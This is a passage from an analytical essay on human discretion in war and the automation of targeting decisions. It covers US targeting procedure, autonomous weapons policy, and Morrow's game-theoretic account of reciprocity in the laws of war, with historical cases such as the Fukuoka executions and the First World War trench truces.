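# Human discretion in war: trust, reciprocity and accountability when decisions on force are automated

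## What discretion means in war and which decisions are being automated

Discretion in war is the freedom of people in the chain of decision to choose, within the law, whether, when and whom to attack. Enemies, victims and publics judge armies by how they use this freedom. Armed forces now have software that finds targets and proposes strikes, and a few weapons pick their own targets after launch. Some choices soldiers used to make are therefore passing to machines, or to the people who design and deploy them.

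An American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 shows the choices that discretion involves. US forces fired on a white Toyota Corolla near the city's airport because they believed it carried a bomb meant for them. According to *Above the law* (2023), an article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, the strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and the car had no connection to any attack. Even believing that it held a bomb, US forces did not have to fire at that moment. They could have watched for longer, waited for the car to reach open ground, moved their troops behind cover, or let it go and accepted the risk. Somebody had to weigh these options against the chance that a real bomb would reach a crowd of soldiers. Before that, somebody had to decide what the pictures showed. The Intercept (2021) described the evidence behind such strikes as often "razor thin". People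 made these decisions and got them wrong, so human discretion does not guarantee restraint.

Discretion is different from following a rule. A soldier who holds fire because the building ahead is a hospital is obeying the law, but he uses discretion when he holds fire on an enemy he could lawfully shoot. When he obeys the law, an enemy watching him learns what his orders are, or how much he fears a court martial. The enemy learns something about the man himself, and perhaps about his army, when he shows restraint that the law doesn't require.

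Technical control, the ability to steer or stop a weapon, also differs from discretion. An operator with an abort button, three seconds to use it and no clear picture of the target has control but no basis for a choice. A commander who picks out a ship and fires a missile that nobody can call back has already made the choice that matters, despite having no control after launch. US policy relies on this distinction. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress, explains that the "human judgment" the Pentagon demands requires a person to assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon. It does not require manual control, so the weapon may then operate by itself.

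### Who decides what in the targeting process

Few armies publish their targeting procedures. The fullest public account of the American procedure is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), which divides targeting into six phases that can overlap and repeat. Different people make the decisions within these phases.

| Step | Who decides | What they can choose |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | The commander sets objectives and priorities; intelligence staff direct the sensors | What to look for, and where |
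| Identification | Target analysts, who open a file on each object and describe its function | Whether the evidence makes it a possible target |
| Vetting | The commander decides whether to ask for it; intelligence agencies reply | Whether a second look is worth the time |
| Legal review and validation | A validation board, with advice from military lawyers | Whether the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the force's own orders on when it may fire) |
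| Approval | The commander of the whole operation; the defence secretary or the president in the most sensitive cases | Whether to approve the list of targets, reject it or change it |
| Strike | Planners match weapons to targets; unit commanders and crews carry out the order | How and when to strike, and whether to stop if the scene has changed |
| Assessment | Analysts report the damage; commanders respond | Whether to strike again |

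Vetting is optional. Commanders ask for it when analysts could easily misidentify an object, or when both soldiers and civilians use it. The intelligence agencies do not have the staff to check everything, and neither their answer nor a lawyer's binds the commander. Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies, but it covers only the places someone has entered. An error in a file can pass through every later step, as appears to have happened before a US missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026.

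Between validation and approval, planners estimate how many civilians a strike is likely to hurt. A named person must then decide whether to approve the strike, taking that estimate into account. The Joint Chiefs rule out deciding "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process" when civilian lives or property are at risk, and they send cases above a set level of expected harm to the defence secretary or the president.

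When a target turns up in the middle of operations, there isn't time for all this, and soldiers use a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. If one aircraft carries both the camera and the missile, its crew may complete everything up to the strike with what the Joint Chiefs call "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process". The Corolla in Kabul was a target of this sort. The same people, or fewer, make the same decisions in minutes, and the pressure to hand some of the work to software is greatest in these cases.

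### Rules that call for judgement

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, limits which options a commander may choose. Its main rules on attack require someone to interpret them on the spot, because they set no fixed numerical thresholds.

Distinction requires attackers to tell military objectives from civilians and civilian property, and to aim only at military objectives. An object qualifies if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying or capturing it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the moment. Its status can therefore change as circumstances do. A school becomes a military objective when enemy troops take up position in it, and may stop being one if they leave. Civilians who take a direct part in the fighting also lose their protection while they do so. The US government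 interprets "military action" broadly enough to include whatever sustains an enemy's war effort, which gives its commanders more lawful targets to choose from than a narrower reading would.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage" that the attacker anticipates. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, so two honest commanders with the same facts may disagree about how many civilian deaths would be excessive in an attack on a radar station. They also have to decide before the attack, based on what they expect to happen.

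Under the rule of precautions, attackers must take feasible steps to spare civilians, including checking the target, considering other weapons and times, and warning people nearby unless the attack depends on surprise. They must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful, which requires someone who is still watching the target and can still stop the attack.

The law also protects people who are out of the fight because they have surrendered or are wounded, sick or shipwrecked. Recognising them takes judgement, but a soldier who has recognised them cannot lawfully attack them. On 2 September 2025, US forces fired a missile at a boat they accused of carrying drugs, and a second strike killed two survivors who were clinging to the wreck. Lawfare reported that December that officials conceded the basic facts, and that the White House and Defense Secretary Pete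 Hegseth maintained that the commander, Admiral Frank Bradley, had decided on the second strike. In AlterNet's *Ex-JAG officer reveals how Trump's Pentagon officials breached 'red line'*, Maurer, a former military lawyer, said the law of war would forbid that strike even if the United States had been in an armed conflict. If Maurer is right, Bradley had no discretion to kill the two men, because doing so was never a lawful option.

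These duties fall on people. Paul Scharre, an analyst of military technology, argued in 2018 on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) that a person may hand a weapon particular functions, such as finding and engaging targets, but cannot hand over the judgement that an attack is lawful. That judgement requires enough information about the targets, the weapon and the surroundings. The attack must also have limits in time, space and type of target, or the judgement will become outdated while the weapon is still searching for targets. Scharre does not conclude that a human must approve every shot. In law one attack can contain many acts of violence, so a single decision can cover many targets, though nobody could sensibly call months of fighting one attack. A good part of the argument over autonomous weapons is about how much one decision may cover, which remains an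 open question.

### Trust, reciprocity and accountability

Discretion matters partly because enemies who see a commander spare or strike a target change what they expect the commander to do next.

Trust between enemies is the expectation that the other side will keep a limit, or mean what it signals, even though it remains hostile. Soldiers who surrender may hate their captors but still trust them not to shoot. Reciprocity means answering restraint with restraint and violation with violation. It is specific when the exchange is direct, as when two armies spare each other's ambulances as long as their own go unharmed. It is diffuse when the return comes later or from someone else, as when an army treats prisoners decently, hoping to encourage a general practice that will one day protect its own soldiers.

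Accountability is the duty of a person or state to explain an act and to bear the consequences if it was wrong. A commander owes this duty to superiors, military courts, a parliament and voters. The enemy and the victims are outside those institutions, and an explanation that satisfies one audience may do nothing for the other. After the Kabul strike, the US Air Force's inspector general found no violation of the law, The Intercept reported. The finding answered the American government's question but did little for the family of the dead.

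The same split appeared in August 2026, when Israel's military prosecutor closed the case of an attack on a World Central Kitchen aid convoy in Gaza. According to The Jerusalem Post, the army admitted that its surveillance staff had mistaken the group's security men for Hamas fighters. The prosecutor acknowledged serious failures but saw no reasonable suspicion of a crime in the commanders' decisions and opened no criminal investigation. Israeli officials had given an explanation and a ruling, but the governments of Britain, Australia and Canada saw no consequence, and their foreign ministers called the outcome "shameful".

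An inquiry can also leave out the part of the process that a victim's family wants to know about. The monitoring group Airwars asked the US military whether artificial intelligence had caused the error in a strike on 2 February 2024 that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. The military replied that it had no indication that AI was used. But Airwars has read hundreds of US civilian harm assessments and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target.

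Discretion also leaves evidence that prosecutors can use. Many drone pilots in Ukraine steer by live video from the drone's camera. T4P's *Legal Assessment of an FPV Drone Attack*, written by lawyers who document war crimes there, says the central question is whether the pilot had the chance to recognise a civilian and went ahead anyway. Proof of that would help to show that the attack was deliberate. If no person saw the target and chose to attack it, prosecutors cannot prove intent this way.

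### Degrees of autonomy

How much discretion people keep depends on which of these decisions software takes over. A decision-support system gathers information and proposes or ranks targets, while a person still formally decides whether to attack. Such a system can influence nearly every decision in the table above without firing a weapon.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, provides the standard definition of an autonomous weapon: a system that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version used "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) observed that the new text omits "human" but still defines an operator as a person.

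The definition includes supervised autonomy, in which the weapon can attack without approval but a person watches and can override it. This is called having a human "on the loop". Defences for ships and bases are the usual example, because missiles may arrive too fast or in too great a number for a person to target each one. In full autonomy, nobody supervises the weapon after launch. Israel's Harpy drone, which finds and destroys enemy radars, has arguably worked this way since the early 1990s.

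The Pentagon separates both from semi-autonomous weapons, which have a human "in the loop" and attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis in Just Security, uses a hypothetical case to show that this distinction can be unclear. A commander sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the swarm then searches the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether the commander or the machines selected those targets.

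Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on how it is used as well as how it is engineered. The American company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can carry out a whole mission by itself, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still decide whether it attacks. A change of procedure could quickly turn the same aircraft into an autonomous weapon.

US policy prohibits none of these categories. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard that American officials have deliberately left flexible. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the policy does not require a human in the loop, although officials and commentators often say it does. New autonomous weapons generally need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. Semi-autonomous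 weapons are exempt, as are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects rather than people. Decision-support software that is not part of a weapon appears to fall outside the policy altogether, which is a large omission given what armies are using.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI. Public support fell as the uses became more lethal and more automated, and fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country.

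### What is in use in 2026

Decision support is the kind of automation used on the largest scale. In the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, US forces relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture. It lists and ranks targets, matches each to a unit and a weapon, and after a strike can process the damage reports into a new list within minutes. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Military Times reported in March that the system also drafted legal justifications for strikes. Software is therefore involved in the intelligence, identification, legal review, planning and assessment steps of targeting. People still approve the strikes, and defenders of the arrangement,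 such as the Global Security Review commentary *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle*, stress that analysts still verify, lawyers still review and commanders still decide. That is formally correct, but how much choice an approver has left depends on the time and information available, and the software now shapes both.

Most known systems in Ukraine do not let the machine choose what to strike. Every Ukrainian drone maker that spoke to Military Times leaves the final decision to an operator. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs one of the firms, gave a practical reason besides protecting civilians: automatic targeting finds fewer than half of targets because most are camouflaged. He nevertheless wants the operator to do less and less. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, pilots picked the final targets on their screens, while the drones could adjust their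 course after losing the radio link.

Russia may have gone further with the V2U, a drone it deployed in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence says the V2U can find, choose and attack targets with no operator involved. The claim comes from Russia's enemy, but both sides have a strong motive to build such a weapon because it could keep attacking when radio links are jammed. A 2021 United Nations report described an earlier case in Libya, in which Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones attacked retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. The manufacturer denies that the drones acted autonomously.

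The United States does not appear to have fielded a fully autonomous offensive weapon. Just Security found no report of one, but also no official statement ruling it out. Preparations are under way, and in September 2026 Hegseth announced a separate command for autonomous warfare. On 14 October congressional auditors published a survey of ten officials who were building ten AI weapons and tools, out of more than 300 AI projects at the Pentagon. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system once in use.

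The Pentagon also rewrote its targeting manual in April 2026 but did not publish it. Bloomberg reporters read the manual, and their story, which NDTV ran as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes a new chapter on the future. The chapter contrasts today's practice, in which a human initiates an action, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and it raises the possibility that the speed of war will require complete autonomy. Commanders remain responsible for the effects and for obeying the law. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Directive 3000.09 is also being revised under a presidential order from June, and Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome* reported that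 officials were still working on it after the September treaty talks in Geneva.

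## How reciprocity keeps enemies within limits

The enemy sees where weapons land and decides how to respond, whether a person or a program picked the targets. During a war, that response is often the only penalty an army has to fear, because no court or police force can make the two sides keep their promises. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a simple model of when fear of retaliation restrains both sides.

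### Restraint as a repeated game

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In war, a side cooperates by keeping some limit, such as not shelling the enemy's field hospitals, and defects by breaking it. Suppose a side scores 5 if it breaks the limit while the enemy keeps it (T, for temptation), 3 if both keep it (R, for reward), 1 if both break it (P, for punishment) and 0 if it keeps the limit while the enemy breaks it (S, for the sucker's payoff). In a single round, a side scores higher by breaking the limit whatever the enemy does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Both sides therefore break it and score 1 each, although each would have scored 3 if both had kept it.

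Wars have many rounds, so a side also has to consider what a violation will cost it later. Let w, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to the next round relative to the present one. An army that expects to win next week has a low w. Suppose that both sides keep the limit until someone breaks it, and that both then break it for good. A side that goes on keeping the limit can expect

R + wR + w²R + … = R/(1 − w)

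while a side that breaks it gets the temptation payoff once and the punishment payoff from then on:

T + wP + w²P + … = T + wP/(1 − w)

Keeping the limit is the better choice when the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − w) and rearranging gives

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

With w at 0.8, restraint is worth 15 and a violation 9, so the army holds back. With w at 0.3, restraint is worth about 4.3 and a violation 5.4, so it attacks. The scores are invented, but the formula shows that restraint requires a higher w when a surprise violation would gain more, and a lower w when a war without limits would be more painful for both sides.

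Passing the threshold makes restraint possible but not certain. If each side expects the other to break the limit, neither can do better than to break it too, so a war without limits is also stable. Permanent punishment is a harsh response to a violation that may have been a mistake. With the same scores, two rounds of punishment followed by a return to restraint will deter violations if w + w² is at least 1, which requires a w of at least about 0.62. A single round won't deter a side that cares even slightly less about the next round than about this one. A more forgiving arrangement therefore works only between enemies who care more about the future than permanent punishment requires.

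### Soldiers, governments and discipline

The simple game treats each country as one player, but governments make the promises and soldiers have to keep them. James Morrow, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, built a theory of the laws of war around this difficulty. In draft book chapters included in IILJ's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009), a collection of New York University seminar papers, he argues that limits hold only if three linked problems have compatible solutions: how soldiers treat the enemy soldiers they face, how the two governments treat each other, and how each government controls its own troops.

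*Modeling Minutia* (Morrow, 2009) describes a battlefield where soldiers from two armies meet in random pairs and never expect to meet again. Each decides whether to commit a violation, such as shooting a man who is trying to surrender. He may do it because he gains from it, or because he fears that the other man will do it to him. Morrow gives both soldiers 0 if neither commits a violation and −1 if both do. Suppose that a soldier who commits a violation against a restrained enemy gains 0.2, less however much his conscience troubles him, and that the restrained enemy loses 1.1. Morrow's equations then allow three outcomes in which no soldier would gain by acting differently, with 23%, 87% or all of the soldiers committing violations. The men and weapons are the same in all three, and only the men's expectations differ. If the restrained soldier's loss rises to 1.4, everyone commits violations.

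These soldiers are protecting themselves rather than punishing anyone, since they will never see the same opponent again. Morrow's examples from the Pacific war fit this pattern. Japanese soldiers sometimes pretended to surrender to lure Americans into the open, and American troops began to ignore white flags and stopped taking prisoners. Direct reciprocity between soldiers requires the same men to face each other for some time, as they did in the trench truces of the First World War.

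For governments, a violation may improve the chance of winning the next battle, but it also increases the losses from the war. The two sides need no agreement if neither gains from violations, and no agreement will hold if only one does. Reciprocity works when each side would gain from its own violations but lose more from the enemy's, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Even then, a side that is about to win is hard to restrain, because it will soon have no retaliation to fear.

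A government that wants to keep a limit must also train its soldiers, monitor them and punish offenders. Monitoring takes resources, and imprisoning offenders leaves the army with fewer soldiers. In Morrow's model, a government either monitors closely enough to deter every violation or does not monitor at all, depending on how hard violations are to detect. Agreements between governments and discipline within armies are linked, because a promise between governments means little if soldiers at the front kill prisoners, and soldiers will not risk accepting a surrender unless they expect the other army to control its men.

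### Noise, and what a treaty adds

Even an army that wants to keep its promises will break some of them. Shells miss, crews misidentify buildings and some soldiers disobey orders. Noise means violations, or apparent violations, that do not reflect a side's policy. The enemy usually sees the damage but not the orders behind it. Japan, for instance, had not ratified the 1929 Geneva Convention on prisoners of war, but in early 1942 it said it would apply the convention with suitable changes. The camps were behind Japanese lines, so the United States had to judge the promise by what it could see on the battlefield.

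Morrow's IILJ draft describes two mistakes an army can make when it can't tell whether a violation was accidental or deliberate. If it retaliates against an accident, the other side may take the retaliation for an unprovoked violation and respond in turn. If it overlooks a deliberate violation, it invites more. Suppose that in each round of the repeated game there is a probability e that an accident sets off the permanent punishment. The weight an army must place on the future for restraint to be worthwhile then rises from 0.5 to 0.5/(1 − e). With accidents in 20% of rounds, it is 0.625. With accidents in half of all rounds, it reaches 1, and no army values the future that highly.

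A public treaty reduces this uncertainty. Because restraint and unlimited war can both be stable, each side needs to know which the other expects. Game theorists call that shared expectation a common conjecture. A treaty puts it in writing, defines which acts count as violations, and publicly lists the states that have accepted it. It also gives armies something precise to teach their soldiers. States that intend to violate the rules have a reason to stay out, so a refusal to ratify is also informative. Morrow reads Japan's rejection of the 1929 convention as an early sign of how it would treat prisoners.

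The wording of a rule matters because governments exploit gaps in it. A Hague declaration of 1899 banned projectiles designed to spread poison gas. In April 1915 German troops at Ypres released chlorine from cylinders rather than projectiles, and Germany claimed that it had broken no rule. Britain and France copied the method once they could. In February 1916 France became the first to use gas shells, which the declaration explicitly prohibited.

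### The record of twentieth-century wars

Morrow tested the theory on wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion, which began in 1899, to the Gulf War of 1991. With Hyeran Jo, his main research assistant, he divided each war into pairs of enemies and rated how each side treated the other on nine issues: aerial bombing, armistices, chemical and biological weapons, civilians, cultural property, conduct at sea, prisoners of war, declarations of war and the wounded. The ratings combined the gravity and frequency of violations. In the IILJ draft, 947 ratings were based on evidence about the case. Of these, 41% showed full compliance, 32% high compliance, 21% low compliance and 6% almost none.

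Enemies tended to behave alike. Both sides had the same level of compliance in 54% of comparisons and were no more than one level apart in more than 90%. This alone does not prove reciprocity, because each rating covers a whole war and both sides might have committed violations independently if the war was savage. Morrow used statistical methods to separate each side's influence on the other, and the pattern remained. Where he could date first violations, he found that once one side had violated a rule, the other had roughly a five-in-six chance of doing so within five days, although the dates cannot show whether it meant to retaliate. Few states kept a limit that their enemy often and seriously broke. Many of those that did had little means of retaliating, such as Ethiopia, which had too few aircraft to answer Italian bombing in the 1930s.

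In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, Morrow reports that treaties mattered mainly when both enemies had ratified them. The raw difference was small, with full compliance in 42% of cases under joint ratification and 39% otherwise. After Morrow controlled for differences between issues and countries, joint ratification was associated with more restraint and with stronger retaliation when restraint failed. Responses to the enemy's conduct were 28% to 162% stronger than in other cases. Ratification by one side had less effect. Democracies complied more with treaties they had ratified, but ratification made no difference to how other governments behaved.

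*Gaming the Laws of War*, Chilton's review of Morrow's finished book, illustrates the argument with German prison camps in the Second World War. About 4% of prisoners from the Western powers died in them, compared with 57% of Soviet prisoners, more than three million people. Germany and the Western powers had ratified the relevant treaties, but the Soviet Union had not. The contrast fits Morrow's theory, but it would also fit an explanation based on Nazi racial ideology, and one case is not enough to distinguish between them.

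The differences between issues were at least as large as the effect of reciprocity. States complied best with the rules on chemical and biological weapons, and worst with those protecting civilians, followed by those on prisoners of war. Morrow attributes this order to noise, meaning violations by individuals. Soldiers cannot use gas unless their commanders issue it, but anyone with a rifle can shoot a civilian. Conduct at sea is in between because it depends on ship captains. On the issues with least room for individual violations, both sides complied fully in 57% of cases when both had ratified the treaty, and in 37% when neither had.

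Noise may not be the whole explanation. Gas often gave only a brief advantage, so governments had less to lose by giving it up. Civilians can seldom hit back at the army that harms them. The evidence that clear rules strengthen reciprocity is also weak. Morrow finds in one passage of the draft that legal clarity has little effect on how strongly states respond, but concludes in another that they respond more strongly to clear violations.

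Chilton questions how far the findings apply to present wars. Nearly every state has joined the Geneva Conventions of 1949, so membership no longer distinguishes governments that mean to comply from the rest. Wars within countries have also become more common than wars between them. If Morrow is right about what ratification reveals, a state that signs under pressure gives its enemies little indication of what it will do. In that case, Chilton suggests, advocates might do better to seek new treaties, on drones for example, than to press reluctant states to join old ones.

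### Violation answered by violation at Fukuoka

Retaliation can also do great harm without enforcing anything, as it did at Fukuoka in southern Japan in 1945. On the night of 19 June, American bombers destroyed 22% of the city's buildings with incendiary bombs. Japanese soldiers executed eight captured American airmen the next day, according to *From execution to reconciliation* (Davis, 2025), a US Army account of a memorial service there. They killed eight more on 10 August, which American investigators judged to be a response to the atomic bombs and the firebombing of the region. On 15 August, about four hours after Emperor Hirohito announced Japan's surrender, they killed another 17.

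Japan had a law that appeared to justify such killings. The Enemy Airmen Act of 1942 classed air raids on Japan as violations of international law and made them punishable by death or at least ten years in prison. Colonel Yoshinao Sato, who led the killings on 15 August, later testified that the act was meant to prevent raids by frightening "the American mothers" and so starting an anti-war movement. By his account, the executions were reprisals, meaning otherwise unlawful acts done to make an enemy stop its own violations. But it was disputed whether the bombing was a violation, and no treaty devoted to aerial bombing, which might have settled the question, had ever come into force.

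The executions could not have stopped the bombing, because a threat can influence an enemy only if the enemy hears of it, and the soldiers present on 10 August had orders to keep the killings secret. By the afternoon of 15 August there were no more raids to prevent. Morrow's IILJ draft presents that day's executions as applying the act, but Davis reports that officers killed the last prisoners to cover up the earlier executions.

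The officers then tried to disguise what they had done. In the University of Virginia School of Law's *Statements Concerning Fukushima*, a collection of trial evidence, a witness named Enatsu describes a meeting held about a week after the surrender. The men there discussed making it appear that the airmen had died in an air-raid shelter during a bombing attack, which would have made a deliberate violation look like an accident of war. In December 1948 a military commission convicted Sato and 24 other officers and sentenced nine of them to death. General Douglas MacArthur later commuted the death sentences.

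### Why the law makes restraint unconditional

The airmen at Fukuoka had no power to stop the bombing. Reprisals often fall on people like them, which is one reason lawyers came to distrust reciprocity. Older rules relied on it. The Lieber Code, written in 1863 for Union troops in the American Civil War, justified decent treatment of prisoners partly by the hope that the enemy would do the same, and it allowed some reprisals.

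After the Second World War and the Holocaust, reformers feared that either side could excuse any cruelty by saying the other had started it. States that join the Geneva Conventions of 1949 therefore promise to respect them "in all circumstances". The conventions also ban reprisals against the people they protect, including prisoners of war and civilians in enemy hands. The ICRC says reciprocity may affect whether a treaty applies between two states, but "there is no reciprocity in respect for treaties". Once a convention applies, an enemy's violations do not release a state from its own duties.

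The law allows other reprisals only in narrow circumstances. Francesco Romani, a legal scholar at the Geneva Academy, sets out the usual view in the *Belligerent Reprisals Series* (2025) on Articles of War, the blog of a law institute at West Point. A reprisal must respond to an earlier violation, aim only to make the enemy obey the law again, and end when the enemy does. It must also be proportionate and a last resort.

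An unconditional duty also limits the damage from noise. If an army mistakes an accident for a policy, the ban on reprisals against prisoners makes it unlawful to take revenge on them. But the ban also removes one of the penalties that, on Morrow's evidence, help keep states within limits. Armies can still respond lawfully, for example by publicising the violation or threatening trials after the war, but these responses are slower and may frighten the enemy less.

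Bryan Peeler, a political scientist at the University of Manitoba, argues in *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* (Articles of War, 2025) that reciprocity has survived the attempt to remove it from the law. He notes that many Western states hesitated to ratify the 1977 Additional Protocols, which extended the protections of the Geneva Conventions, because they feared that irregular fighters would not show the same restraint. More recently, Ukraine has presented its treatment of Russian prisoners as proof that it respects the rules and has said it expects the same from Russia. Peeler attributes reciprocity's persistence to the benefits governments hope to gain from compliance, common ideas of fairness, and the legitimacy armies gain when others see them keep the rules.

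*Reciprocity Without Retaliation* (Peeler, Articles of War, 2026) uses the political scientist Robert Keohane's distinction between specific and diffuse reciprocity. The Geneva Conventions removed specific reciprocity as a legal condition, but prisoner exchanges between Russia and Ukraine show that it continues in practice. Diffuse reciprocity can survive when an enemy returns nothing, because a state may still earn a better reputation or the support of allies. Peeler recalls that after the attacks of 11 September 2001 some Americans wanted to depart from the Geneva protections because terrorist groups did not observe them. Senator John McCain, a former prisoner of war, replied that the United States had to observe them to keep its own claim to decent treatment. Peeler also describes reciprocity as recognition of the enemy as a moral being, which is a separate matter from whether it makes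 armies comply.

Peeler argues persuasively that governments still reason this way. His broader claim, that compliance depends on it, is harder to test. If a better reputation, support from allies and a sense of identity all count as something returned, almost any motive for obeying the law becomes a form of reciprocity. The narrower version has better evidence, since Morrow found that enemies respond to each other's conduct. A survey experiment in Chilton's *The Laws of War and Public Opinion* also gives qualified support to the view that democracies may comply when they expect the enemy to comply too.

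Warring parties also use retaliation to argue over what the rules are. In spring 2025 both Russia and Ukraine spoke of "symmetrical responses" to each other's attacks. Hezbollah warned that it would fire on Israeli towns it had previously spared if Israeli strikes kept killing Lebanese civilians. Romani thinks such acts and threats can help enemies work out a common standard when they disagree about what a rule requires. This can succeed only if each side can tell which of the other's acts were deliberate, and automation changes how well they can do so.

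### What automation does to noise

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that its enemy has abandoned some limit, such as sparing hospitals. Suppose also that an enemy that has abandoned the limit has an 80% chance of visibly violating it this month, while one that still means to keep it has a 20% chance of doing so by mistake. In 1,000 such situations, 100 enemies would have abandoned the limit, and 80 of them would visibly violate it. Of the 900 that still meant to keep it, 180 would violate it by mistake. A government that sees a violation should therefore put the chance that its enemy has abandoned the limit at 80 in 260, or 31%.

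Changing only the rate of mistakes greatly changes that probability. The last column assumes a second violation the following month, with an unrelated cause.

| Chance that a compliant force causes a visible violation in a month | Probability of a changed policy after one violation | After two unrelated violations |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 97% |
| 20% | 31% | 64% |
| 40% | 18% | 31% |

When machines are more reliable, each violation is stronger evidence that the enemy has changed its policy. Suppose the victim retaliates once it thinks such a change more likely than not. If the enemy's force errs 5% of the time, the victim retaliates after the first violation. An enemy who has abandoned the limit then faces an 80% chance of prompt punishment, which should help deter him. But a compliant enemy whose equipment fails once will also suffer retaliation. If the force errs 20% of the time, the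 victim would let the first violation pass, whether it was deliberate or accidental.

Automation could reduce noise. Megan Ezekannagha, a fellow quoted in the Strauss Center's *AI and U.S. Army Counterfire Under the Law of War* (2026), argues that AI systems for firing back at enemy artillery can strengthen compliance by "improving target validation, reducing uncertainty" if soldiers use them properly. Software also does not loot or take revenge for a dead friend. If commanders control what it may attack, violations against civilians would depend more on a decision at the top, as the use of gas does. Morrow's ranking of issues suggests that states find it easier to enforce limits of that kind. But central control also makes a decision to commit violations easier to carry out, because some soldiers would refuse the order and an automated weapon may not need a soldier to carry it out. In Morrow's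 IILJ data, 20% of the cases in which violations were state policy fell into the worst category of compliance, against 1% of those in which individual soldiers were responsible.

Unreliable machines create the opposite difficulty, because malfunction becomes a usable excuse. If compliant forces cause violations 40% of the time, the probability that the enemy has changed its policy is only 31% even after two unrelated violations. A government that wants to attack hospitals could hide its attacks among genuine faults, much as the officers at Fukuoka hoped to hide their killings among the deaths from bombing. The excuse has limits, because an army that keeps using a weapon it knows fails this often has chosen to accept the failures, and its enemy may reasonably treat that choice as a policy.

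The victim's conclusion also depends on what it believes the weapon's error rate is, and armies have good reasons to keep the true rate secret. After a bad strike, an honest government and a dishonest one will both say that the weapon failed. An honest government could support its claim by releasing technical records or letting outsiders inspect the system, but this might expose military secrets. Its claim will also be harder to defend if it has spent years advertising the weapon's precision.

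A weapon that seldom fails can still produce frequent violations if an army uses enough of them. Zakaria's *Iran and the new arithmetic of war* cites reports that the United Arab Emirates detected 1,422 drones in eight days of Iranian attacks in 2026. If one drone in a thousand hit a protected building through a fault, a campaign with that many drones would have a 76% chance of at least one such strike. At one in ten thousand, the chance would be 13%. The table concerns the chance that an enemy sees a violation in a given period, so a lower error rate per drone may not reduce noise if the number of drones grows faster.

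Automation also changes how mistakes are distributed across an army. When one pilot misreads a building, others may read it correctly, but drones that share software can all make the same mistake until someone corrects it. If a fault caused them to identify a certain type of ambulance as a rocket launcher, they might attack ambulances in several towns on the same day. An enemy would normally take such a pattern as a sign of orders from above, but a software update could also produce it overnight.

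Here the 97% in the table is much too high, because it applies only if the two violations had unrelated causes. If one fault could have caused both, the second strike adds almost no evidence, and the probability should stay near the 64% that followed the first. A victim that does not know the drones share a fault may count every strike as further proof. The same mistake could turn a crisis between states into a war.

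When a soldier commits a violation, his government can court-martial him, which helps to show the enemy that he acted against policy. When a software fault causes violations across a drone fleet, the nearest equivalent is to ground every drone that runs the software. If the strikes stop at once, the enemy has some reason to believe that they were a mistake, though a government could also have ordered deliberate strikes to stop. Grounding the fleet is more convincing because the army loses the use of its drones, but an army that depends on them may be unwilling to do this in the middle of a battle.

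## Restraint that soldiers choose for themselves

Governments can impose limits on force, but soldiers have sometimes settled limits directly with the enemy. The best-known case is the "live and let live" system on the Western Front in the First World War. Because each man decided where to aim, troops in opposing trenches were able to avoid doing each other serious harm, sometimes for minutes and sometimes for months, although their generals wanted them to fight.

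### How the trench truces worked

The main evidence comes from a 1980 study of trench warfare by the British sociologist Tony Ashworth. He used diaries, letters and memoirs from nearly all of the 57 British divisions, averaging more than three sources per division, and a smaller number of French and German accounts. The political scientist Robert Axelrod drew on this material in *Excerpts from The Evolution of Cooperation* to test his theory of how cooperation arises between rivals.

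Truces often began with meals. In November 1914 a British soldier noticed that the front went quiet after dark, when parties from both sides were probably fetching food. After a couple of quiet nights, the British parties were laughing and talking on the way back. Heavy rain also stopped the fighting, and the quiet sometimes continued after the rain ended. Some units agreed truces by shouting or signalling, but headquarters suppressed these by court-martialling several soldiers and punishing whole battalions. Unspoken arrangements were harder to stop. In the summer of 1915 a soldier wrote that his side could easily shell the road full of ration wagons behind the German trenches, but the Germans would then cut off British rations too.

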